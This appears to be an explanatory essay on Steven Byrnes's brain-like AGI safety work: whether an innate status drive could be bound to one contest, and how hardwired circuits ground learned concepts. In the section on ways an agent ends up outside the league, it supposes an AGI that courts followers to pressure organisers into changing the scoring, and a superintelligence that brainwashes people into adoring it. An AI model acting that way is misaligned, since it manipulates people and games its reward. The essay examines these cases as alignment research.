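# Tying an innate status drive to a single contest in brain-like AGI

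## What would it mean to tie a status drive to one contest?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn to do almost anything a capable person can do. It would run on the same principles of learning and thought as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written more persistently than anyone else about how to make one safe. He works at Astera, which also employs people who are trying to build one. He set out the problem in a series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), and much of his work since then is about what the programmers of such a machine should reward.

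People will practise for years so that those whose opinion matters to them will think them good at something, and a designer might want a machine to have the same motivation. But the wish for status also makes people vain, quarrelsome and dishonest. One compromise is to build in the wish but tie it to a single contest, so that the agent cares a great deal about its standing in that contest and not at all about its standing elsewhere. Whether a designer could do that depends on how a brain-like AGI would come to want anything.

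### How a brain-like AGI would come to want things

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to differ from every known algorithm, but he wrote in *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished* that the aspects relevant to safety would have much in common with one variety of RL, actor-critic model-based RL. "Model-based" means the agent builds a world model, a learned and continually revised set of concepts about the world, other people and the agent itself, and uses it to predict what its possible actions would lead to. "Actor-critic" means one part of the agent, the actor, proposes thoughts and plans, while another part, the critic, estimates how much reward each will lead to.

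Reward and the critic's estimate are easy to run together, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart. Reward comes from fixed code. The estimate, or learned value, comes from experience. A hungry child finds food rewarding without any lessons, but has to learn that the sound of a certain cupboard door is good news. In textbook notation the value of a situation *s* is

V(*s*) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

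the expected sum of the rewards that follow *s*, where the discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The cupboard door has a high V and no r of its own.

Byrnes finds the same split in the brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* he uses the name Learning Subsystem for the parts whose output starts out useless and becomes useful within a lifetime: the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and some others, which make up more than 90% of the brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds what the genome specifies in advance, which Byrnes compares to the rules in tax software that attach a certain form whenever the taxpayer lives in a certain state. For example, it triggers goosebumps when the body is cold, and when the body is underfed it triggers hunger and starts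 rewarding the cortex for finding food. These built-in rewards and reactions are innate drives. With different drives, two similar learning algorithms can produce different desires, much as one game-playing program becomes good at chess or at Go depending on what its programmers reward.

An AGI on this plan would have the same two parts, with programmers in the place of evolution. Its source code would have a slot for the reward function, and Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, calls the choice of what to put there by far the most important place to intervene. But the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to the world model. The Learning Subsystem has to learn concepts such as grades, debt, popularity and soy sauce (Byrnes's examples), and league position would be another. Any attempt to tie a drive to a contest therefore has to overcome the grounding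 problem, which is how to connect a built-in circuit to the right learned concept.

Nothing forces a designer to include a status drive. Byrnes files status with the social instincts, which he thinks a mind can do without and still be intelligent; his evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual instincts and understand the world all the same. An AGI would have such a drive only if someone worked out how the human one operates and then chose to copy it. (Byrnes himself lists status-seeking among the things that AGIs are probably better off without.)

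All this rests on a theory that is some way from proof. A sympathetic essay in the magazine *Asterisk* cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions carry detailed, species-specific instructions. But the essay also says that neither the biology nor the algorithm in Byrnes's account is fully worked out, and that testing it properly would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. A larger uncertainty is whether general AI will resemble the brain. Byrnes doubts that large language models will grow into general intelligence and expects AI researchers to converge on something more brain-like, a view that overlaps with Yann LeCun's. If he is wrong, according to the essay, his model has little to offer AI safety.

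### Status, prestige and dominance

Status is standing relative to others. *Effects of dominance and prestige based social status on competition* ties it to the perceived level of some trait that people value, such as physical strength, salary or academic achievement. Because status depends on what others perceive, a brilliant mathematician whom nobody has heard of has none.

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that people reach high standing through dominance or prestige, a distinction summarised in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*. Dominance is influence through fear of violence or of losing access to resources. Prestige is influence that others freely grant to someone with unusual skill or knowledge because they want to be near that person and learn from them. Many social species have dominance, but Henrich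 and Gil-White argued that only humans have prestige, because only humans depend so heavily on learning from one another. According to research reviewed in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, the two are largely independent and both raise a person's standing, in small traditional communities as well as rich Western societies.

Byrnes suspects that separate innate drives lie behind the two routes. In *Social status part 2/2*, he described a drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he later folded the first into the broader Approval Reward, the innate reward a person feels when someone who matters to them feels good while thinking about them. On this view, Approval Reward leads people to want prestige, seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms. He still treats the drive to feel feared as a separate circuit. Brain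 imaging cannot yet settle whether he is right, because almost no imaging study separates freely given deference from rank in general, as *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out.

The difference matters to a designer because a drive for prestige pushes an agent to be good at the contest, or at least to seem good at it. A drive for dominance would be satisfied just as well if rivals were too frightened to enter.

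### The theorem-proving league

Suppose an AGI competes against people and other machines in a theorem-proving league. Each week the organisers publish a set of unproved statements, and the entrants send in proofs. A program checks every step, and human judges mark the valid proofs for insight and elegance. A public table ranks the entrants. For the rest of the week, the AGI helps a group of chemists, answers letters and argues with colleagues about software.

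The league is the arena, a single contest with its own participants, rules and audience. It gives the agent two things to care about, its position in the table and the judges' regard. The position is a number that a program can read without understanding anything. The judges' regard is much closer to what Approval Reward responds to in people, but it is much harder to detect. A programmer could already reward the number directly, but it is less clear whether that would amount to a desire for standing.

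Nobody seems to have published the single-contest design as a proposal, although an obscure precedent may exist. It combines published ideas, most of them Byrnes's. The most similar published idea is a suggestion in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* about whose approval an AGI should want. Byrnes remarks that parents can't stop their teenagers from admiring the wrong people, but programmers could choose the people an AGI admires and use ordinary video classifiers to recognise them.

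Choosing the audience only partly determines the contest. A judge who admires the agent's proofs may also enjoy its jokes, so a reward based on the judge's pleasure will reinforce the jokes too. Byrnes raises a version of this problem. He writes that if the AGI wants the approval of someone called Hugh, its designers have no fine control over which of Hugh's preferences it will learn to satisfy. Hugh expresses approval on every rewarded occasion, but honesty or good mathematics may be present on only some of them.

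The designer needs a binding, meaning a tie between the status drive and one arena, the league, that meets three conditions. Let A be the set of situations that belong to the league, and let D(*s*, *t*) be the status drive's response in situation *s* after the agent has been learning for time *t*.

- Inside the arena the drive responds. For *s* in A, D rises and falls with the agent's standing. A slide from second place to fifth should sting, and should send the agent back to work.
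- Outside the arena the drive is silent. For *s* not in A, D is zero whatever the agent's standing there. If a chemist remarks that a rival system is far better at chemistry, the status drive contributes nothing.
- Both of these hold for every later *t*, however much the agent learns.

Outside the league, the agent may still have reasons to do chemistry well, such as curiosity or a wish to help, but ranking above others isn't one of them. Neither of the first two conditions is much use alone, because a drive that responds to every sort of rank satisfies the first, and an agent with no status drive satisfies the second.

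The third condition is the hardest to meet, because the designer draws the boundary of A once, in the designer's own terms, while the agent keeps revising the concepts it uses to recognise the league. Early on, the agent may know "the league" only as a web page with a table and a few faces on a screen. A year later it understands that the table is a file on a server, that the judges have favourites, and that mathematicians elsewhere keep an informal ranking which they take more seriously. The organisers may also have replaced half the panel by then. The binding has to keep picking out the same contest through all these changes. If things outside the arena come to satisfy the drive, the result is drift.

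### Three ways to end up outside the league

After a year, the agent might start seeking a large online following. It might post proofs in a showy way, spend hours answering admirers and track its follower count. This behavior could have three different explanations, and in one of them the binding is intact, even though it seems to have broken.

The reward signal itself may have spread beyond the contest. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, describes Approval Reward in people as firing most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other, and generalizing from there. Picturing a friend's admiration brings a faint version of the same reward, and in *Social drives 2* Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day. He places this generalization inside the reward function, upstream of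 the reward signal, so the new situation produces real reward rather than just a prediction of it. Admiring followers resemble admiring judges in many ways, so a circuit that responds to judges could easily respond to followers too. More subtly, an agent working on a chemistry problem might picture the judges being impressed by it and be rewarded for that. The drive would then shape how the agent does chemistry, even though the imagined audience is the intended one.

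Or the reward may have stayed where the designer put it while learned value spread to other things. Suppose the followers often pass on useful lemmas, so the AGI tends to do well in the league in weeks when they are active. The critic learns this pattern. In the earlier notation, the followers' praise then has a high V but no r, like the cupboard door. From outside, this can be hard to distinguish from an innate drive. Byrnes makes a similar point about curiosity. An AGI working on a better solar cell may seek new information just as if it were innately curious, because it has learned that doing so tends to work.

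In the remaining case, the agent still cares only about the league, but it wants a hundred thousand devoted followers because it has calculated that they could press the organisers to change the scoring. Byrnes gives an extreme example in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he stages an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that a superintelligence that wanted human admiration would brainwash people into adoring fans and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The optimist answers that approval also gives rise to pride in one's own virtues, which need not lead to such schemes. A league-bound agent with the pessimist's motives would have no reason to brainwash the public at large, but even without any drift in its drive, it would pose some danger to the judges and to anyone whose computers could help it prove theorems.

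One thought experiment for telling the cases apart is to convince the agent that its followers can no longer affect anything in the league. If they were only a means, it should lose interest at once. If they had acquired learned value, its interest should continue for a while and then fade, because no reward sustains it. These two cases blur together, because an agent with a good world model can revise some of its values by thinking. If the reward signal itself had spread to followers, the news should make little immediate difference. Byrnes compares the human case to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider cannot get out does not promptly end the anxiety.

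These failures need different remedies. A reward circuit that more accurately distinguished the league from everything outside it would help with the first failure and perhaps somewhat with the second. It would not help with an agent that wants exactly what its designer intended and acts in the wider world to get it.

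## How can a hardwired circuit respond to something the agent has to learn?

The grounding problem arises in people as well as in machines. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics stings because it implies that she thinks her listener is stupid. The circuit that produces the sting came from the genes, which contain nothing about Rita. The listener had to learn everything needed to understand the remark, including who Rita is, what politics is about and how people hint at things they would rather not say outright.

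The cortex stores what it learns as unlabeled patterns of activity. Byrnes compares the cortex's contents to a vast list of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Genes can't connect a circuit to the pattern for "Rita thinks I'm stupid" because they can't specify in advance which neurons will hold it. The layout of the cortex helps a little, since some regions deal mostly with sound and others with sight. But hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you attractive is very different from hearing from Jun that Fang does, even though the brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of data.

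The brain can learn the connection only if its learning algorithm gets a signal that marks its answers as right or wrong, so a theory of the sting has to explain where that signal comes from. Byrnes thinks this problem has a solution, but he admits that it might not, in which case his claim that the cortex learns from scratch would be false.

### Learning to fear spiders

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) introduces the parts of his explanation with an easier case, fear of spiders. He thinks the brainstem contains a detector for spiders scuttling across the field of view. It picks up only simple blobs and patterns of motion, so it responds to centipedes and harmless spiders but misses a venomous spider that sits still.

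Byrnes argues in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) that such detectors have to be crude. He places them in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem too small and low-resolution for good image processing, and the human genome has only about 25,000 genes to specify everything. The innate human face detector, for which he says there is some evidence, seems to respond to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. In mice, the detector for swooping birds responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field.

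People also tense up when someone tells them that a spider is behind them, and a blob detector could not trigger that reaction. Byrnes explains it with a short-term predictor, a supervised learner that finds which active concepts predict an innate reaction and can then trigger the reaction. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* describes the predictor's three connections to the rest of the brain. The context is a large set of signals, most of them irrelevant. The output is a prediction of whether the reaction is about to happen. The supervisor is a signal that arrives a moment later and provides the correct answer.

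Byrnes gives the learning rule in words. In the simplest textbook version, the output is a weighted sum of the context signals,

ŷ(*t*) = w₁x₁(*t*) + w₂x₂(*t*) + … + wₙxₙ(*t*),

and each weight then changes by

Δwᵢ = η · [y(*t* + τ) − ŷ(*t*)] · xᵢ(*t*).

Here xᵢ is a context signal that is 1 when a certain concept is active and 0 when it isn't. Its weight wᵢ measures how strongly that concept pushes the output up. The label y is 1 if the innate reaction occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and it arrives after a short delay τ, which is 0.3 seconds in Byrnes's toy example. The learning rate η sets the size of each correction. The difference in square brackets is the error, and the weights don't change when it is zero.

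Suppose η is 0.1, all the weights start at zero, and a child sees a spider run across a basement wall. The brainstem detector fires, so y is 1. The concepts "spider" and "basement" are both active, and each gains a weight of 0.1. After many such encounters, each weight approaches 0.5, because together they predict the reaction exactly. The child then goes down to the basement when there is no spider. The output is 0.5 and the label is 0, so "basement" loses weight, while "spider" is inactive and keeps its weight. Seeing spiders in the garden increases the weight of "spider". Eventually nearly all the weight is on "spider", even though the brainstem has no concept of spiders.

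Such a predictor can learn quickly because the label specifies what the output should have been, whereas a reward signal only indicates how well things went. Byrnes thinks the brain has many such predictors, each forecasting a different signal, and that some of them, connected in a feedback loop, make up the critic. Predictors also complement reflexes. A hardwired flinch at any fast-growing blob works from birth. A learned flinch may take a few blows to the face to acquire, but it can use cues that no gene could specify, such as knowing that one is on a golf course.

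Once trained, the predictor can trigger the reaction alone. In what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode", the Steering Subsystem responds to the prediction as if the brainstem detector had fired. The reaction then serves as the label for the prediction that caused it, so the error is zero and the predictor's weights don't change. They change only when the Steering Subsystem overrides the prediction with its own signal.

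### Four ingredients of a social instinct

Byrnes builds social instincts from four ingredients. The first is a set of innate detectors like the one for spiders. For social purposes the important ones respond to members of one's own species, by their faces, voices, gait, touch or smell. He is confident that nearly all animals have such detectors, because nearly all animals mate, fight, herd or care for their young, and so behave differently towards their own kind. He proposes that the detectors all switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is another member of the same species.)

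The second way is through short-term predictors. One of them learns which concepts go with the flag, and can then switch the flag on when a person thinks of an absent friend.

The third ingredient is control over attention and learning rate. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. The brainstem detector fires, the label is 1, and the update rule would link the fright to Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks an involuntary reflex prevents this by turning the person's eyes and attention to the spider, so that different concepts are active when the label arrives. He also suggests that the learning rate, η, is above zero only while the person is attending to what is in front of them. Daydreams and memories can then trigger the predictor without retraining it.

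The fourth, a brief readout of what someone else is feeling, is the most complicated. Suppose a person sees Zoe, their tyrannical boss. The conspecific flag comes on and, according to Byrnes, briefly turns attention away from the signals from the person's own body. The cortex still has its concepts of stress, pleasure and so on, and these now settle into whatever state best fits the rest of the current thought, which is about Zoe. If Zoe seems stressed, the concept of stress becomes active.

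The Steering Subsystem can't read that concept directly, so a predictor has to translate it. Byrnes proposes two predictors for bodily arousal. One takes visual concepts as its context and learns that meetings with Zoe are stressful. The other takes concepts of feelings as its context and learns, only while the person is attending to their own body, that the conscious feeling of stress goes with actual stress. When the person's attention is on Zoe, this second predictor gives the Steering Subsystem a reading of Zoe's stress.

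The update rule shows why this second predictor should stop learning at such moments. When someone watches another person get punched in the stomach, the active concepts overlap with those for being punched oneself, so the predictor predicts a wince and ŷ is above zero. But the observer isn't hit, so y is 0. If η stayed positive, each such scene would train the predictor to stop responding to other people's pain.

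Byrnes warns against calling this process empathy. It lasts a fraction of a second, takes no effort, and can feed envy or gloating as easily as kindness. The process conveys only feelings. A person can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but the Steering Subsystem could do nothing with that information. It has signals for arousal, pain and pleasure, but none for saxophones. On this account, the human brain could have an innate response to a judge's pleasure but not to a place in a league table as such.

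### From compassion to the wish for approval

Byrnes's main example of an instinct made from these parts is what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. He presents it in diagrams, but a rough formula captures most of it:

r = g · f · a · p.

The reading of the other person's feelings, p, is positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. The gate g is 1 when the conspecific flag is on and 0 otherwise, so one's own feelings don't count. The friend/enemy setting f is positive for friends and negative for enemies. The momentary jump in bodily arousal on noticing the person, a, reflects how much seems to be at stake. The result, r, is reward.

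When Ahmed is a friend, compassion makes his pleasure rewarding and his distress unpleasant. When he is an enemy, the signs flip and his distress becomes rewarding. Other instincts and experience determine who counts as a friend. Byrnes suggests, for example, that someone who gives you food when you are hungry will gradually come to count as more of a friend. A friendly neighbour and a friendly boss may have the same f, but the boss's moods matter more because the boss usually has a much higher a.

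The formula doesn't specify what Ahmed is pleased about, but Byrnes argues that the timing of the reward can produce a wish for admiration without an extra part to detect whether his pleasure concerns you. He thinks the brainstem has a detector for receiving eye contact, and when Ahmed makes eye contact with you, he is nearly always thinking about you. The same is true when someone turns to face you, even in sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey". These events trigger the circuit especially strongly, so it delivers much of its reward when the other person is pleased with you, and people come to want that.

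In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the occasions when the circuit fires into four kinds and names the reward that comes with each.

| | Other person is thinking about you | Other person is not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward | Sympathy Reward |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward | Schadenfreude Reward |

These are names for clusters of situations in a person's life, and all four come from one circuit, so Approval Reward has no separate circuit. A designer who copied the circuit to get a wish for approval would also get compassion and spite, and could change the proportions only by changing when or how strongly the circuit fires.

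Byrnes's impression is that strong compassion and a strong wish for approval don't tend to go together, even though his theory attributes both to one circuit. He explains this by differences in what triggers the circuit. He imagines a woman named Phoebe who barely reacts to people in the background but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she has a strong wish for approval and comparatively little compassion. He suggests that many autistic people have the reverse pattern, because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. The theory also seems to predict that extraverts and thrill-seekers lean towards status over compassion, but he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

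The factor a helps determine whose approval matters. Byrnes now thinks that people want to be admired by anyone who seems important to them, liked or not, as long as that person isn't an enemy. He used to think that they want to be admired by those they admire. His nine-year-old son worked tirelessly to impress his parents but hardly cared about the adoration of a four-year-old visitor. In the league, the agent would therefore have to recognise the judges and also feel that dealing with them was high-stakes. Anyone else who became that important to the agent could start to compete with the judges.

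### The drive to feel feared

Fear needs a separate circuit because the compassion/spite circuit detects only pleasure and displeasure. Byrnes sketches one with the same basic design, in which the conspecific flag and a predictor together produce a signal that the other person seems to feel fear or submission. Arousal scales this signal, and the result is rewarding. Like the first circuit, this one responds most strongly when the other person is making eye contact, so being feared is more rewarding than merely seeing somebody afraid.

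The evolutionary argument for the circuit is that an animal whose rivals submit gets first access to food and mates without a fight. Byrnes points out a flaw in his own design. If a bully threatens two friends and one of them gives in, the circuit could reward the other for seeing it. He suggests switching the circuit off whenever the observer is also afraid.

In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes doubts that people have any further innate drive to lead. People who are admired or feared tend to get their way, so he thinks the two drives are enough to explain why some people seek to be in charge. Nothing in either circuit represents rank.

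### How much of this has evidence behind it

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the account goes on. He considers the learning and steering division, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid", and he feels "pretty good" about attention control and the readout of feelings. His proposed circuits for compassion, approval and fear, which matter most for a status drive, are much newer and more speculative, and he calls them oversimplified at best.

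Direct neural evidence becomes scarcer in the same order. Experimenters have found groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control innate social behaviour, and other hypothalamic cells that coordinate the response to hunger. Byrnes also cites, in a discussion of the short-term predictor, a 1982 study in which Carter, Witt, Kolb and Whishaw reported that infant rats without a cortex appear to suckle normally. These findings support the idea of a Steering Subsystem that works without much learning.

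Byrnes guesses that the relevant predictors are in the amygdala, the lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens. He guesses that the conspecific flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and he doesn't know where the friend/enemy setting would be. A 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues found that rats free trapped companions, but only those they are on friendly terms with. This looks like compassion with a friend/enemy switch, but Byrnes points out that rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require reading its feelings. He proposes finding the face detector and tracing its outputs to see whether they converge on something like the flag. A full wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help, and he thinks one is achievable within years.

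One reader suggested that the genome might preset a few of a predictor's weights, so that the predictor starts with a rough version of the right answer and improves on it. Byrnes would bet against this in humans, although he mentions fruit-fly neurons that might work that way. He also says it would change little, because almost everything in the adult network would still come from learning.

### Cannell's proxies and the imprinted gosling

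Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and blogs about neuroscience and AI, reached a similar solution in a different way. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he calls it correlation-guided proxy matching. He divides the brain into an old part and a new part, which roughly match Byrnes's Steering and Learning Subsystems. The old part contains a proxy, a simple circuit that approximates a concept the new part will probably form. Early in life, some patterns in the new part fire at the same time as the proxy. The brain connects the innate reaction to the pattern that matches best, and the reaction then benefits from any later learning that refines the concept.

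The proxy can be very crude, because it only has to match its target better than it matches anything else around at the time. Cannell's example is the face detector in babies, which he describes as little more than a detector for smiley faces. In an ordinary nursery, mostly faces set it off, even though it would be useless for recognising anybody.

Byrnes considers Cannell's idea very much on the right track, and their accounts overlap a great deal. An innate detector that supplies labels to a short-term predictor is one way to match a proxy to a learned concept. The accounts differ more over what happens afterwards. Cannell expects the learned concept to take over from the proxy once the two are connected, whereas in Byrnes's spider example the crude detector can keep correcting the predictor for life.

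The standard biological example is filial imprinting, in which a young bird attaches itself to something it sees soon after hatching. Goslings imprint between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follow the object around. The object is nearly always their mother, but goslings separated from her have imprinted on other animals, boots and boxes. Cannell takes such mistakes as evidence for his theory, because a proxy works only if early life resembles the conditions in which it evolved. In other conditions, a gosling may match the proxy to the wrong object.

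Byrnes describes imprinting in his own terms in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. A predictor reserved for "mother" receives visual signals as its context. During the critical hours, a crude detector in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus, sends the predictor a label of 1 whenever something vaguely mother-like appears. Afterwards, the Steering Subsystem permanently sets the error to zero. The predictor's output travels along a genetically specified line, so an innate circuit can use it to reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes thinks this is plausible but says he hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is right.

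His sketch of young children's fear of strangers uses similar parts, but the predictor never stops learning. An unfamiliar adult frightens the child by default. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the child relaxes, and the predictor learns to expect comfort the next time. The child's tie can be revised, unlike the gosling's, because the Steering Subsystem lets their predictors learn at different times.

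Imprinting is also an easier problem than a status drive. A mother goose is visible, so a visual detector can at least point towards her, but "she thinks well of me" doesn't look like anything in particular. Cannell suggests that the brain finds abstract targets in steps. In his example of jealousy, it first connects attraction to a particular person. Cues such as that person's gaze, smile, voice and laughter then help it find the concept "the person I want is attracted to someone else". Byrnes's readout of feelings is also a way to get from visible cues to hidden states. Neither proposal has nearly as much experimental support as imprinting has as a behaviour.

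The two men disagree about whether humans have an innate status drive. In his replies within *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Cannell denies that they do. He thinks infants have a general drive for empowerment, meaning control over what happens to them and a wide range of future options. In his view, they soon discover that what their parents think greatly affects what they can do, so they try to influence what their parents think.

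Byrnes strongly believes that the drive is innate. He argues that children crave admiration very early, even when it brings them no obvious benefit, and that adults would be more thrilled to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. He also says the wish seems to exist in every culture but varies greatly between individuals, as sensitivity to pain does. These are everyday observations, and Cannell's theory can explain some of them, since a drive that children acquire from their parents would also appear early and everywhere. The Tom Hanks example is harder for it to explain, because if people wanted admiration only for its usefulness, their taste for useless admiration should fade. If Cannell is nevertheless right, the human brain contains no status circuit for a designer to copy, and a brain-like AGI with a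 general wish for control might start seeking status from whoever had power over it.

### What fixed code can choose

A designer has more tools than evolution did. Byrnes has video classifiers in mind, and Cannell suggests finding useful circuits inside a trained agent and installing them as proxies in the next one. Suppose the league's designer builds a detector for smiles on the judges' faces and uses it to supply the label. The designer allows learning only during the weekly judging session, and has the code pull the agent's attention to the judges whenever they look up from a proof. The designer can write all of this as fixed code without knowing how the agent represents anything.

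The hardwired circuit can't control which concept the predictor learns to use. Suppose that whenever the judges smile, two of the agent's concepts are active together: "the judges admire my proof", with weight w₁, and "the judges are enjoying themselves", with weight w₂. Any pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 predicts the smiles with zero error, so learning stops at the first such pair it reaches. If both weights start at zero, both end at 0.5, and half of the drive's response comes from the concept of the judges enjoying themselves, which the designer never meant to reward.

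In the basement example, visits without spiders separated the two concepts. The designer could likewise arrange sessions in which the judges enjoy themselves but think little of the agent's proof. Those sessions would have to be labeled 0, but the judges would still be smiling, so the designer would need a detector that could distinguish admiration from amusement. The predictor was supposed to make such a detector unnecessary.

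## Can rank itself be an innate goal?

Byrnes's circuits contain nothing that represents rank, yet many people pursue rank for most of their lives. LessWrong writer Eli Tyre argues from this, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, that natural selection attached human motivation to the abstract idea of status. Byrnes thinks no genetic mechanism could do that. The disagreement matters to the league's designer because "standing in this league" is also an abstract idea, and a narrower one.

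### Tyre's argument

Tyre was answering a familiar argument about AI. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who want sex and use condoms, rather than people who want above all to spread their genes. Pessimists conclude that a training process can select hard for one thing and still produce a mind that wants something else.

Tyre thought status was a more encouraging case. The marks of high status vary enormously between cultures, but people everywhere learn to recognise them. People also plan for status over decades, in careers that didn't exist when the human brain evolved. It seems to make little difference whether the local marker is money, technical skill, military success or academic citations.

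After much criticism, Tyre called his post badly written and narrowed his claim. He conceded that evolution had failed to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness (success at passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry), and that his argument doesn't show that aligning AI is easy. But he still rejected one explanation of evolution's failure, which he had once believed. According to that explanation, evolution can build in desires only for things close to the senses, such as the taste of sugar, and could never have made people want something as abstract as genetic fitness.

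Tyre's counterexample compares status with sexual attraction. Heterosexual men tend to be attracted to certain visible features that were signs of health and fertility. A man who learns that a woman with those features is infertile still finds her attractive, so he wants the features themselves. Tyre can't list similar features for status. He expects that Byrnes could name some sensory evidence that the brain uses to build the concept, such as how long other people look at you. But people also work for a reputation on internet forums where they can't see each other's faces, so they must want more than to be looked at.

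Several commenters objected to calling this a success, since natural selection wasn't aiming at status. One argued that any agent that develops coherent goals will show some pattern in them afterwards, and that the hard part with AI is choosing the pattern beforehand. Tyre agreed that an AI that reliably pursued the wrong thing would be a failure, but he was still impressed that genes could connect a person's planning to a concept that each brain has to learn for itself.

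### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees with Tyre that something innate lies behind status-seeking, as his dispute with Cannell shows, but he denies that it aims at status itself. In a 2026 discussion of his own proposals, he wrote that status is "just too abstract" to be an innate goal. The brain plainly makes people want status, he says, but a genetic mechanism could not be specific enough to make them want status and nothing else.

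Byrnes illustrates the limits of genes with a programming example he devised for a related claim about self-deception. Suppose someone gives you code that trains an image classifier from scratch on pictures you don't control, and asks you to edit the code so that the finished classifier will be confused about the tyres of one particular model of car. Byrnes says that no edit would work. This limit applies less to a designer than to evolution, because a programmer who also chose the pictures could produce the confusion quite easily.

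Approval Reward also leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms. Byrnes thinks it produces each of these motives directly, just as it produces the wish for status, so they aren't merely indirect ways of gaining status. He points out that these motives can conflict. Some people stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them for it, and some care what a cartoon character would think of their conduct. If rank were the innate goal, such people would be acting against it. A defender of the status theory could say they have another audience in mind, perhaps posterity, but an explanation that flexible would be hard to test.

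In an earlier exchange with Tyre, Byrnes questioned whether a status-seeker needs a concept of status. He imagined Bob, who wants to sit with the cool kids at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a film star. An observer would call both wishes status-seeking, but Bob may never have noticed that they have anything in common. In Byrnes's explanation, a system in Bob's brainstem or hypothalamus marks each imagined future as desirable, and Bob then plans for each one separately. Similarly, a caveman could plan to get meat one day and vegetables another without a general idea of eating.

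Tyre replied that people steer towards prestige in extremely varied forms, which suggests to him a learned concept connected to planning. He accepted that a collection of narrow adaptations was the default hypothesis. But Byrnes was proposing that one innate system could give Bob both wishes without Bob's world model needing a concept that covers both.

Byrnes explains the forums by upstream generalization, in which the reward starts in face-to-face meetings and spreads to exchanges of messages. He thinks this works because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the concept of happiness, which an innate circuit can use. Genetic fitness gives the circuit nothing similar to use. People also can't observe their own fitness in time to learn from it, because the result comes after they die.

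The two theories should make different predictions when admiration and rank don't go together. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to sycophantic digital friends, which would give them plenty of apparent admiration without raising their standing among other people. Someone who wanted status itself should lose interest on realising this, whereas Approval Reward could keep responding to the flattery.

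### The target and the arrow

Tyre himself raised a serious difficulty in a footnote. "Social status" might just be a name people gave, after the fact, to whichever parts of ancestral status-seeking survived the move to modern life. If so, human motivation only appears to have succeeded in targeting status.

One commenter on Tyre's post developed the idea, arguing that genes lead people to seek various things, and that people then form the concept of human status to describe what they see each other seeking. With different genes, people would have sought different things and called those status. The commenter also said that a wider concept covers rank in all animals, but that humans don't pursue it. Learning that grooming is a mark of status in some primates had not made the commenter want to be groomed. The commenter still accepted Tyre's restated claim that evolution can create agents with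 abstract goals.

Byrnes suspects part of the dispute may have no definite answer. If the word "status" gets its meaning from what people pursue, it may be pointless to ask whether Approval Reward is a drive for status exactly or for something that merely overlaps with it. He also thinks Tyre uses "concept" in two senses, as something active in a particular person's brain and as a category that an outside observer finds useful. Bob's behaviour may fit the observer's category without Bob having the concept.

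Another commenter thought that Tyre had run together four things:

- A person's motivation can depend on a model of the world, and not only on direct sensory rewards.
- A person can plan for a goal explicitly over months or years.
- Someone's efforts in different settings can all serve a single purpose.
- A goal can match a definition that doesn't depend on watching what people seek. Genetic fitness has such a definition, because it comes from evolutionary theory.

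The commenter considered the first two common. People show both when they plan to have children, for example. The last two seemed rare, even for status. Most people have various motives more or less related to status, and the commenter hadn't seen anyone define status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it.

The league's designer needs the fourth item on the list, and can't later redraw the league's boundary to fit whatever the agent has come to want. Tyre's examples are good evidence for the first two items, but years of ingenious planning for prestige don't show that the planner has a precisely specified goal.

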